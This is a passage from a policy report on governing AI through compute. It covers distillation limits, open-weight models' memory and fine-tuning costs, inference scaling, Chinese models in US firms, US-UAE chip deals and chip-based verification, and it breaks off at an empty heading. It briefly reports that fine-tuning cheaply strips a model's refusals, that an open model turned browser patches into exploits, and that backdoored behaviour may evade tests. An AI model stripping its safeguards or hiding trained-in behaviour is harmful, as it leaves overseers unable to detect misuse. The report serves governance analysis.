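Shevlane suggests limiting how many requests each customer can make. But 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average only about 670 per account, or 22 a day over a month. A limit low enough to stop that would annoy many ordinary users. So the provider has to work out which accounts belong together, for example by checking identities and payments or looking for similar requests.

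Limits on requests work better when there are few users. A company with 75 approved users, each limited to 200 requests a day, would need almost three years to collect 16 million answers. But it could collect 800,000 in less than two months, so the provider would need to monitor what the requests were about as well as how many there were. The provider could also withhold the model's intermediate reasoning, which would give a copier less to learn from.

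Restricting the recipient's compute helps less than it might seem. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on those 16 million answers, at about 2,000 tokens each. Using the standard formula, this takes:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

A Chinese company can rent 758 H100s at one foreign data centre without triggering the November rule, and those chips could do this distillation in about 12 hours. The total compute is less than a seven-hundredth of the EU's threshold for closer scrutiny. The developer would first need a good model to improve, which takes far more compute to train, but it could start from one with published weights. It would also need chips to serve the finished model to many users. Compute limits can therefore restrict how widely a developer offers a distilled model, but they do little to stop the distillation.

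### Depending on someone else's switch

The provider's control is the main drawback for the recipient. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI was also vetting security researchers before giving them its more capable models. A bank or electricity company that didn't get access had to defend itself with weaker tools than other companies had.

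A provider can withdraw access after granting it. Anthropic's terms allow it to reduce or withdraw access to the security programme at any time, at its "sole discretion", if it sees a breach of its policies. A provider may also raise its prices, retire a model or start refusing requests it used to accept. If a health ministry had built its appointment system around a hosted model, any of these changes could disrupt care.

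Dennis and colleagues warn that many countries may come to rely on foreign AI for growth and public services while having little influence over how companies develop it. A powerful government could then use access to that AI to pressure these countries into policies they would otherwise reject. The provider's records make the relationship even more unequal, because they may reveal what a country's ministries are working on.

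Putting the weights in a local data centre can keep those records in the country, but the host still depends on the developer if the developer controls the key. A longer-lasting key would give the host more time to find another supplier if the developer stopped renewing it. With a 30-day key, the host would have up to a month, but a host that was misusing the model could also continue for that long.

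A recipient can protect itself by negotiating rules on when a provider may cut it off, using more than one provider, or keeping an open-weight model as a backup for essential services. Even a weaker backup may be enough to keep a hospital's appointment system running, though it would be a poor substitute for Mythos Preview in finding software flaws.

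## Published weights and falling compute requirements

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without depending on a foreign provider, whether they are a hospital keeping a backup or a criminal gang. Nobody can recall published weights, so hardware is the main thing users still have to obtain. The amount they need depends on whether they want to run one copy, adapt the model, or run many copies at once. Compute measures can do little to stop someone from running a single copy or adapting the model with a small amount of compute, but they can limit how widely anyone uses it.

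### Running one copy

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer normally keeps all the weights in fast memory:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs two. Rounding the weights to 4 bits usually makes the answers a little worse but reduces the model to 35 GB, which fits on one H100 and is only slightly too big for the best gaming card. These figures are minimums because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

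The leading open-weight models are now much larger. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release of the weights in early November. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The formula gives a size of 1.4 terabytes, but Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, puts the real figure at about 1.56 terabytes.

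| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Fewest H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | 16 | 140 GB | 2 |
| 70 billion weights | 8 | 70 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion weights | 4 | 35 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 | 1,400 GB by the formula, about 1,560 GB in practice | 20 |

H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a user would probably rent 24. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, that would cost $120 an hour. Moonshot also lists a Dell server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips as suitable, and eight of those chips together have enough memory. Few people could run this model at home, but a university department or an organised criminal group could afford to rent the chips for an afternoon. Twenty-four H100s would be about 3% of the 758 at which the November rule starts to apply to Chinese customers.

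Kimi K3 also needs less arithmetic than its size suggests. It consists largely of 896 "experts", or sections of the network, and uses only 16 of them for each token. Including the shared parts of the network, each token uses 104 billion weights. Export rules based on operations per second are therefore a poor guide to who can run one copy, since the main obstacle is memory.

### Adapting the model

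Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. It can teach a model a company's style or a local language, and it can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from July 2025, took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It uses 22 billion weights for each token. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, enough text for about 750 novels, takes:

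6 × (2.2 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

This fine-tuning takes about 1/360,000 of the compute used for the original training. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, fine-tuning takes about nine chip-hours and the original training 3.4 million. At $5 per chip-hour, fine-tuning costs less than $50 and the original training about $17 million. Real jobs cost more because they run less efficiently and the first attempt often fails. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP, estimates that removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in compute.

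Adjusting every weight takes several times as much memory as running the model. But users can keep the original weights fixed and train a small add-on, which takes far less memory than adjusting every weight.

Making a strong model much stronger can take far more compute than removing its refusals. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training on practical tasks, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The model's score on the company's own test of long coding projects rose from 56% to 61%. A shortage of chips could slow this kind of training.

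Developers can also take precautions before they publish weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot says it cut hacking data from training before it released the weights. This should be harder to reverse than training the model to refuse, because a user needs suitable data as well as compute to restore the skill. However, a user who has both can still restore it.

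### Running very many copies

Suppose an organisation wants a million AI agents based on Kimi K3.1 Pro to work at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. Each token takes about two operations for each of the 104 billion active weights:

1,000,000 × 50 × 2 × (1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP per second

If each H100 runs at 10% of its peak speed, as in a busy service, this takes about 105,000 chips, which even a state would struggle to hide. A cluster of 758 H100s could run about 7,200 such agents, which is still a large workforce for a fraud or hacking campaign.

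Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that the amount of compute someone has limits how many copies of a model they can run, as well as how capable a model they can train. Governments that oversee large clusters could therefore act quickly against large-scale harmful use. Cloud companies have withdrawn service before, as when Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

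Limits on compute help more against harms that require running many copies of a model. Reading every message in a country or flooding it with personalised propaganda takes many copies, but finding a way into one company's network may take only one. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave the Chinese model GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't reached users yet. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, which is too little spending for any plausible limit on compute to prevent.

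### Two effects of better efficiency

Training a model of a given ability also takes less hardware over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. According to Pilz and colleagues, better chips increase the number of computing operations a given sum buys, and better training methods increase the performance those operations produce.

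When either rate improves, a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A developer that keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and training methods become three times as efficient each year. A year from now, a smaller developer could match it with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a leading developer that still used 10^26 FLOP could train a model that would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP today. The compute used for the largest training runs has also grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, the leading developer would use 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year from now, equivalent to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods.

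Developers with the most compute can stay ahead while others match their earlier results. Pilz and colleagues expect these leading developers to encounter most of the dangerous abilities first and others to acquire them later. In the meantime, developers can test for such abilities and warn governments, and defenders can use the leading models to fix weaknesses. Governments can also restrict other things an attacker would need, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

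Staying ahead doesn't always protect the leader. Some tasks have a ceiling beyond which a better model makes little difference. Handwriting software has recognised digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so anyone who reaches that level has nearly caught up with the leader. If an older model were already good enough to help design a dangerous pathogen, a defender's newer model might still fail to find a cure in time.

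When a developer publishes a model's weights, small developers can download them instead of waiting until they can afford to train a comparable model.

### How quickly requirements fall

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient. One, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the training compute a developer needs to match a given result fell 2.7-fold a year. That means it halved about every 8.4 months, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study.

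*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure. For each level of ability, the author looked only at models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. This is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but such models may have learned from stronger models' answers, and their own training compute doesn't include the compute behind those answers. The result also depends on the author's subjective weightings.

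The table shows when 758 H100s could complete, in 90 days, a training run that needs 10^26 FLOP today. Those chips can perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so the requirement has to fall about 43-fold.

| Estimate | Fall in required compute each year | Time until 758 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2-fold | 5.4 years |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 3.8 years |
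| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6-fold | 2.1 years |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 11 months |

A threshold set today could therefore last for most of a government's term or be out of date within a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that compute requirements fall several-fold a year but advises against trusting the exact numbers.

Developers with few chips may catch up more slowly than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress may come from using more compute, because some newer methods save the most in very large training runs. If so, the performance effect is stronger than the access effect.

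Trained models are also getting cheaper to use, though at very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) grouped models into bands by their scores on a set of difficult science questions. The lowest price for using a model fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring band and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. In October 2025 the gap was about three months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, so the longer gap may be closer to what users notice.

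The gap is short given how unequal the developers' resources are. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation from the leading models may partly explain why the gap is so short.

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyberattacks. Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 leading the open-weight models. The House committees report that in September an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. Anthropic had expected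 similar models to appear within 6 to 12 months.

That leaves defenders about half a year to prepare. Attackers are already using open-weight models. The committees cite public reports that an attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest financial institutions in late September and early October. However, polls listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found no detectable rise between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Such polls could miss attacks on companies, but they are some evidence against a sudden wave of cybercrime.

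Similar performance takes a little longer to reach home computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The models it could run had up to 40 billion weights, which take up 20 GB when each is stored in 4 bits. Epoch AI warned that the real delay might be longer because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. Once a model with a given capability fits on a gaming card, export licences and customer checks can't realistically control who runs it.

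### Getting more from a model after training

A user can also make a finished model more capable by letting it do more computation for each question. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or work as an agent that uses tools and checks its own results. Moonshot lets users set K3's thinking effort to low, high or maximum. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, K3 scored 43.5% without tools and 56% with them, using the same weights.

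The simplest method is to try many times. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 150 attempts. Repeated attempts are most useful when a program can recognise the right answer, as it can when the task is to break into a test computer. They help much less if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

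For K3.1 Pro, 150 attempts of 20,000 tokens each would take about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. Twenty-four H100s running at 10% of their peak speed could do this in less than five minutes.

This weakens rules that depend on the size of a training run. *Beyond Training*, also by Ansari, gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason for longer or try repeatedly. The smaller run is well below the EU's threshold. Ansari also lists fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an already trained model as ways around a training threshold.

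Extra inference also gives compute controls a new use, because training happens once but the extra reasoning takes compute every time. If a million people each asked K3.1 Pro for one 20,000-token attempt a day, the service would need about 490 H100s. If each wanted 150 attempts, it would need about 73,000. An attacker with one valuable target can easily afford the extra compute, but giving millions of users the same advantage requires a large data centre.

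A fixed limit on chips would allow more AI agents to run over time. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A government that wanted to keep the number of agents constant would have to lower its limit accordingly.

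### Controls on the use of finished models

Ansari classifies 20 ways to govern inference and considers four parties that might try to defeat each one: the developer who trained the model, the company that runs it, the person who uses it, and anyone who fine-tunes it or builds an agent around it. According to Ansari, the measures ready today work only if the company running the model cooperates and the users trying to get around them aren't highly skilled.

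Anyone with enough chips can run and fine-tune an open-weight model. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes the protections inside the model, such as its training to refuse requests. Controls outside the model can remain in place. For example, a cloud company that offers Kimi K3.1 Pro can still check its customers' identities, limit their requests and close their accounts, even if somebody has removed the model's refusals.

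These controls no longer apply when a user runs the model on private hardware, which Ansari treats as a gap in the taxonomy's coverage. A government could try to close part of the gap through the companies that rent out chips, but customer checks designed for training are hard to apply to inference. A developer planning a large training run is a single, identifiable customer with a long contract, while inference involves a vast number of small requests, many of them from other programs. Checking each request would also intrude much more on people's privacy than checking a training run.

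Of the three needs, running many copies is the easiest for these controls to address. A cloud company may not notice a customer running one copy on 24 chips, but it will know who is renting 10,000. It can ask that customer which model they are running and for whom, without reading everyone else's conversations.

### For and against publishing weights

Published weights let researchers examine a model's inner workings and repeat one another's experiments without the developer's permission. Users also no longer have to depend on a provider that might read their records, raise its prices or cut them off.

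Competition is another benefit, although its value is hard to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a middle path on open-weight models, acknowledges that evidence on their economic effects is limited. It relies on comparisons, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes worldwide in the long run. But software needs little hardware, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least 20 H100s. A country without chips may gain very little from published weights unless someone also shares compute with it.

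The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that it cannot be undone. Pilz and colleagues note that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after many people have used a model. By then, the developer can only warn people and publish a safer version, which someone with bad intentions has no reason to use.

Supporters of publishing can reply that attackers already have other open-weight models, so a new one adds only the risk from what it can do beyond those. This is convincing for a model that is no better than its open-weight rivals, but not for the first one with a new dangerous ability, which may be the release that matters most. A developer could delay publishing until defenders had used stronger closed models to prepare, but a competitor might publish first.

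Pilz and colleagues would give weights only to responsible researchers. This would preserve most of the scrutiny that publishing weights allows, but it would not help a ministry that wants independence or a start-up that wants a cheaper supplier. People who disagree about publishing weights often differ over which of these benefits they value, as well as over how dangerous the models are.

### Chinese models in American companies

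The House committees concluded in their report, published on November 20, 2026, that American companies are already choosing Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. The committees spent seven months investigating how companies use these models, drawing on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

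Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the developers anything. The US lawmakers accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

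The committees worry most about dependence on the models, which they compare to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. A model may be even harder to trace, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. The committees add that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

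The comparison with Huawei is limited because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer stops cooperating, although it may not get the next version. Such a company depends less on the developer than one that uses a hosted model. The security concern is more serious, since the committees warn that ordinary tests may not detect unwanted behaviour that a developer has trained into a model.

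*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, listing the AI components in each product, and building American open-weight models. American models would reduce dependence on China, but anyone could download them, including the hackers and Chinese developers the committees are worried about. Their developers would have to decide which abilities were safe to publish, as Moonshot did.

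Export controls can't do much about the models that American companies already use, because those run on chips in the United States. The controls might also encourage Chinese developers to publish more. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that China promotes open models partly because it is more limited at the frontier. A developer without enough chips to serve customers around the world also has a reason to publish its weights, since customers then supply the chips.

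## Agreements that trade access for safeguards

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a country that wants to run one for millions of people needs a lot of chips, and the governments that control the chip supply can ask for something in return for access. The United States has taken this approach furthest with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which has plenty of money and energy but no advanced chip factories.

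### The UAE and G42

G42, the UAE's leading AI company, is state-backed and used to have close ties to China. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that, under American pressure, G42 began removing its Chinese hardware and selling its Chinese investments. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies said that security assurances backed the deal.

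Accounts differ on how the Biden administration viewed Microsoft's partnership with G42. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* says the administration was reluctant to let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE and required G42 to cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* says the administration supported the partnership while tightening chip controls.

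China was a concern for two reasons. A source told Reuters in early 2025 that organised smugglers were moving AI chips there from the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore. Chips that stayed in the UAE might also serve Chinese customers, since Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business both operated in the country.

President Trump agreed to a much larger scheme when he visited the Gulf in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with G42 leading a group of American partners. The partners said that G42 would build the first part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, and that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, would operate it. In return, the UAE promised to invest in digital infrastructure in the United States.

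The two governments published few of the terms. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* said the administration hadn't disclosed crucial details and might not have settled them. Reuters reported that the UAE might be able to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

The first approval was much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). A GB300 does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the full allowance was equivalent to about 88,000 H100s, still well above the basic three-year quota in the abandoned AI Diffusion Framework. Microsoft, which has its own data centres in the UAE, said that month that it had licences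 for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, an older and slower chip.

Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported in December 2026 that G42's data-centre company had finished two buildings with a combined 200 megawatts of computing capacity and was preparing to bring them into service. That is 4% of the campus's planned capacity. A Saudi project described below allows about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, and at that rate 200 megawatts could run about 64,000 chips. The buildings could therefore power more chips than G42's first allowance, but the chips may not have been installed yet.

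### Who checks the data centres

Soon after Trump's visit, the UAE's ambassador in Washington described the safeguards in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). Approved Emirati organisations would follow strict physical and cybersecurity rules, known as the Regulated Technology Environment. Outside experts would validate the system, and both governments would oversee it. Regular audits would check that nobody diverted the chips or used them without permission. The governments also planned a working group to monitor progress, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New US-UAE AI Partnership Will Ensure Protection of Critical Tech* (2025).

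G42 also monitors its customers. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that its data centres record enough technical data to reveal changes in computing activity that might mean a customer is training a model large enough to threaten national security. This is a practical use of workload checks, but G42 collects the data itself and profits from the customers it monitors. G42's chairman was also the UAE's national security adviser when the governments made the deal. Independent auditors therefore matter more here than at an ordinary cloud company.

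In February 2026, G42 offered to replace periodic audits with continuous tracking of where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that G42 designed the system for Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI and chip supply. The UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* calls the system the Common Operating Picture.

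Continuous tracking would make it harder to move chips after one audit and return them before the next. Auditors would still need to visit, because an operator might falsify its reports. The State Department said in April that G42 and its partners were exploring such tracking as an addition to existing safeguards. According to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the department also promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

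### Chips without a licence

Three months later, BIS lifted most of the licence requirements it had used to impose conditions. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on July 10. It lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, import advanced AI chips without a licence. G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) can do the same.

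Other companies in the UAE still need a licence, unless they persuade the Commerce Department to add them to the list. G42 also needs a licence to pass its chips to an unlisted local company. The exemption for G42 and Core42 ends on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. If they haven't become American companies by then, they have to apply again.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that the United States gave away a lot for very little. In their account, G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions that came with earlier shipments. The rule also removed limits on Chinese customers' remote access, because those limits were part of the licences. The US government now has less information and legal power to help protect model weights stored in the UAE.

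Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would give Washington more oversight. But Leber and colleagues found no new security commitments and no visible concessions on the UAE's relations with China or Russia. They suggest the administration may have wanted to strengthen ties with an influential partner, and note that people close to Trump have benefited from Emirati connections.

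Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disagrees and has called some of the commentary "inaccurate", according to Combs (2026) in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. G42 has a strong reason to keep its safeguards, because BIS will soon decide whether to renew G42's status. But the company may behave differently once that status is secure.

The November 2026 rule on remote access seems to have restored one of the lost conditions. Morrison Foerster describes it as a worldwide control on how chips are used, and under the July rule, G42's approved status doesn't override such controls. If G42 is covered, it can rent no more than about 300 GB300s to Chinese companies without a licence, which is less than 1% of its first allowance.

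If G42 broke the rules, BIS could take it off the list, let its exemption lapse or refuse future licences. OpenAI and Oracle could stop running their services. None of these measures would recover chips that G42 already owned. Leber and colleagues point out that continuing war in the region may make American companies slower to invest there.

Saudi Arabia has followed a similar path more slowly. In November 2025, the state-backed company Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 the same day. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that Humain announced plans in October 2026 for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, with larger deployments from mid-2027. Saudi Arabia hasn't received an exemption like the UAE's, but Leber and colleagues expect it, Israel and other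 Gulf states to ask for one.

### Chips for Peace

Under the Gulf deals, recipients agree to protect American technology. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who studies AI governance, proposed a broader bargain in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The United States and its allies would make three linked commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and to work together to stop non-members from undermining the first two.

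Under such an agreement, recipients would get a share of the benefits, and members would have to regulate their own frontier developers. National regulators would do much of the checking for compliance. If a country didn't comply, members could deny it the chips and data-centre access that made the offer attractive.

The threat of withholding chips is harder to use against a country with little interest in training frontier models. A government that wants 500 chips for its hospitals has less reason to fear being denied 50,000, although losing those 500 could hurt it badly. The plan also places obligations on countries at the frontier. The United States, which has no federal compute threshold, would have to regulate its own companies before it could credibly ask other countries to regulate theirs.

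### Shared compute pools

Countries could also build a data centre together and share time on it. The European Union and its partners already do this with supercomputers through an organisation called EuroHPC. In 2024 the United Nations' advisory body on AI proposed a global fund that could pay for shared computing power for countries without enough of their own.

Suppose 50 countries shared a pool of 10,000 H100s equally. Each would have the use of 200 chips all year. By the estimates in the previous section, these could give about 400,000 people a day one long answer from Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a country used its share for training instead, at 40% of the chips' peak speed, it could perform:

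200 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP a year

A country that used its share of the chips for a year would reach only a quarter of the EU's threshold for closer scrutiny, so four countries would have to combine their shares for a year to reach it. One country would need all 10,000 chips for about ten months to perform 10^26 FLOP, and the other members would notice.

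Members would have to accept the pool's customer and workload checks. If a member broke the rules, the operator could suspend its access within minutes. These controls make a pool one of the safer ways to share compute, and pooling avoids the need to track chips in 50 countries.

The difficult decisions are political. EuroHPC gives members computing time partly in proportion to what they pay, a rule that would leave the poorest countries with very little. Members also have to agree on where to put the machines, knowing that the host government could seize them or cut off their power. Several smaller sites would reduce that risk but cost more to run.

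### Safety as a condition of benefit sharing

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets out a plan with three pillars: redistributing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and building skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The paper also examines what recipient countries need to have in place before they can use what they receive.

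The pillars can be seen as a bargain in which a recipient gets the first two in return for accepting the third. Each pillar would need its own checks. Ordinary auditors can follow money, but monitoring dangerous capabilities may require the customer, location and workload checks that earlier sections describe.

Keeping the pillars separate could also make penalties fairer. If a ministry rented its chips to a forbidden customer, a donor could stop sending chips but keep paying for teacher training. If all the benefits came as one package, the donor would have to choose between overlooking the breach and punishing people who had nothing to do with it.

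### Agreements built into chips

The agreements so far depend on inspectors, operators or suppliers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how countries could instead rely on FlexHEG chips, which carry a second processor that checks the AI chip's work against a set of rules. A recipient would own powerful chips but accept the second processor and its rules.

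The researchers describe two main kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the chips provide proof of how they have been used, and governments decide how to respond to a violation. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the rules automatically. The first is easier on the recipient, which can explain itself in a dispute before its data centres stop working. The second works faster and leaves less room for favouritism.

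Either kind would need an international body to approve the design and oversee production. The body would also register chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips that lack the device. Intelligence agencies would search for violations, as they do for nuclear weapons programmes. Aarne and Petrie accept that the system would miss small amounts of compute, but they expect it to cover the most powerful models.

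Countries would also have to trust the device. People have long suspected that the US National Security Agency put weaknesses in two American encryption standards, and a hidden flaw in a physical enclosure may be even harder to find. To address this, rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification and put both in every device, which would lock if their outputs didn't match. Aarne and Petrie hope the extra cost would be modest, for example raising the security overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

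Countries outside both blocs, like Brazil or Indonesia, could trust such a device as long as the blocs didn't collude. That is better for them than trusting the United States or China alone. But the protection is incomplete, because the two rivals may both want to keep other countries away from frontier AI.

### What the nuclear treaty exchanged

O'Keefe's title echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to help other countries with civilian nuclear technology. Some of that help contributed to India's first nuclear test, in 1974, which used plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had given India the reactor and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes.

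The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, set clearer terms. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and its members agreed to cooperate in developing it. The five countries with recognised nuclear arsenals promised to negotiate disarmament.

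If a country breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states each have a veto. Members of the treaty can also leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The UAE accepted an even stricter nuclear bargain in a 2009 agreement with the United States. It agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it now has four power reactors. Al Otaiba cites this cooperation as evidence that the UAE can also protect AI chips, but inspecting chips would be very different from inspecting nuclear technology.

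| | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between civilian and dangerous use | Most reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons typically need about 90% | The same chips can do both, depending on the software |
| Amount that concerns inspectors | 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | No fixed number, because the compute needed for a given ability falls every year |
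| Evidence of a violation | Tiny particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth | Records and power readings, which the operator may be able to falsify |
| Supplier's hold after delivery | A reactor uses up its fuel and needs more | A chip works for years |
| Making another copy | Each bomb needs more material | Anyone can copy a model's weights |

Digital licences that expire would make chips more like reactor fuel, since owners would need regular renewals to keep using them. In some ways, chips are easier to control than uranium. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas many countries mine uranium, and a chip can cryptographically sign a statement about its identity.

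The political bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may be harder to repeat than the technical one. Most countries could give up nuclear weapons and still get what they wanted from nuclear power, but a country that gives up large-scale AI training may lose the chance to build its own AI industry. An agreement that let the United States and China keep training frontier models while restricting everyone else would also repeat the treaty's most resented feature. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament more than half a century ago, and they all still have nuclear weapons.

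### When conditions become coercion

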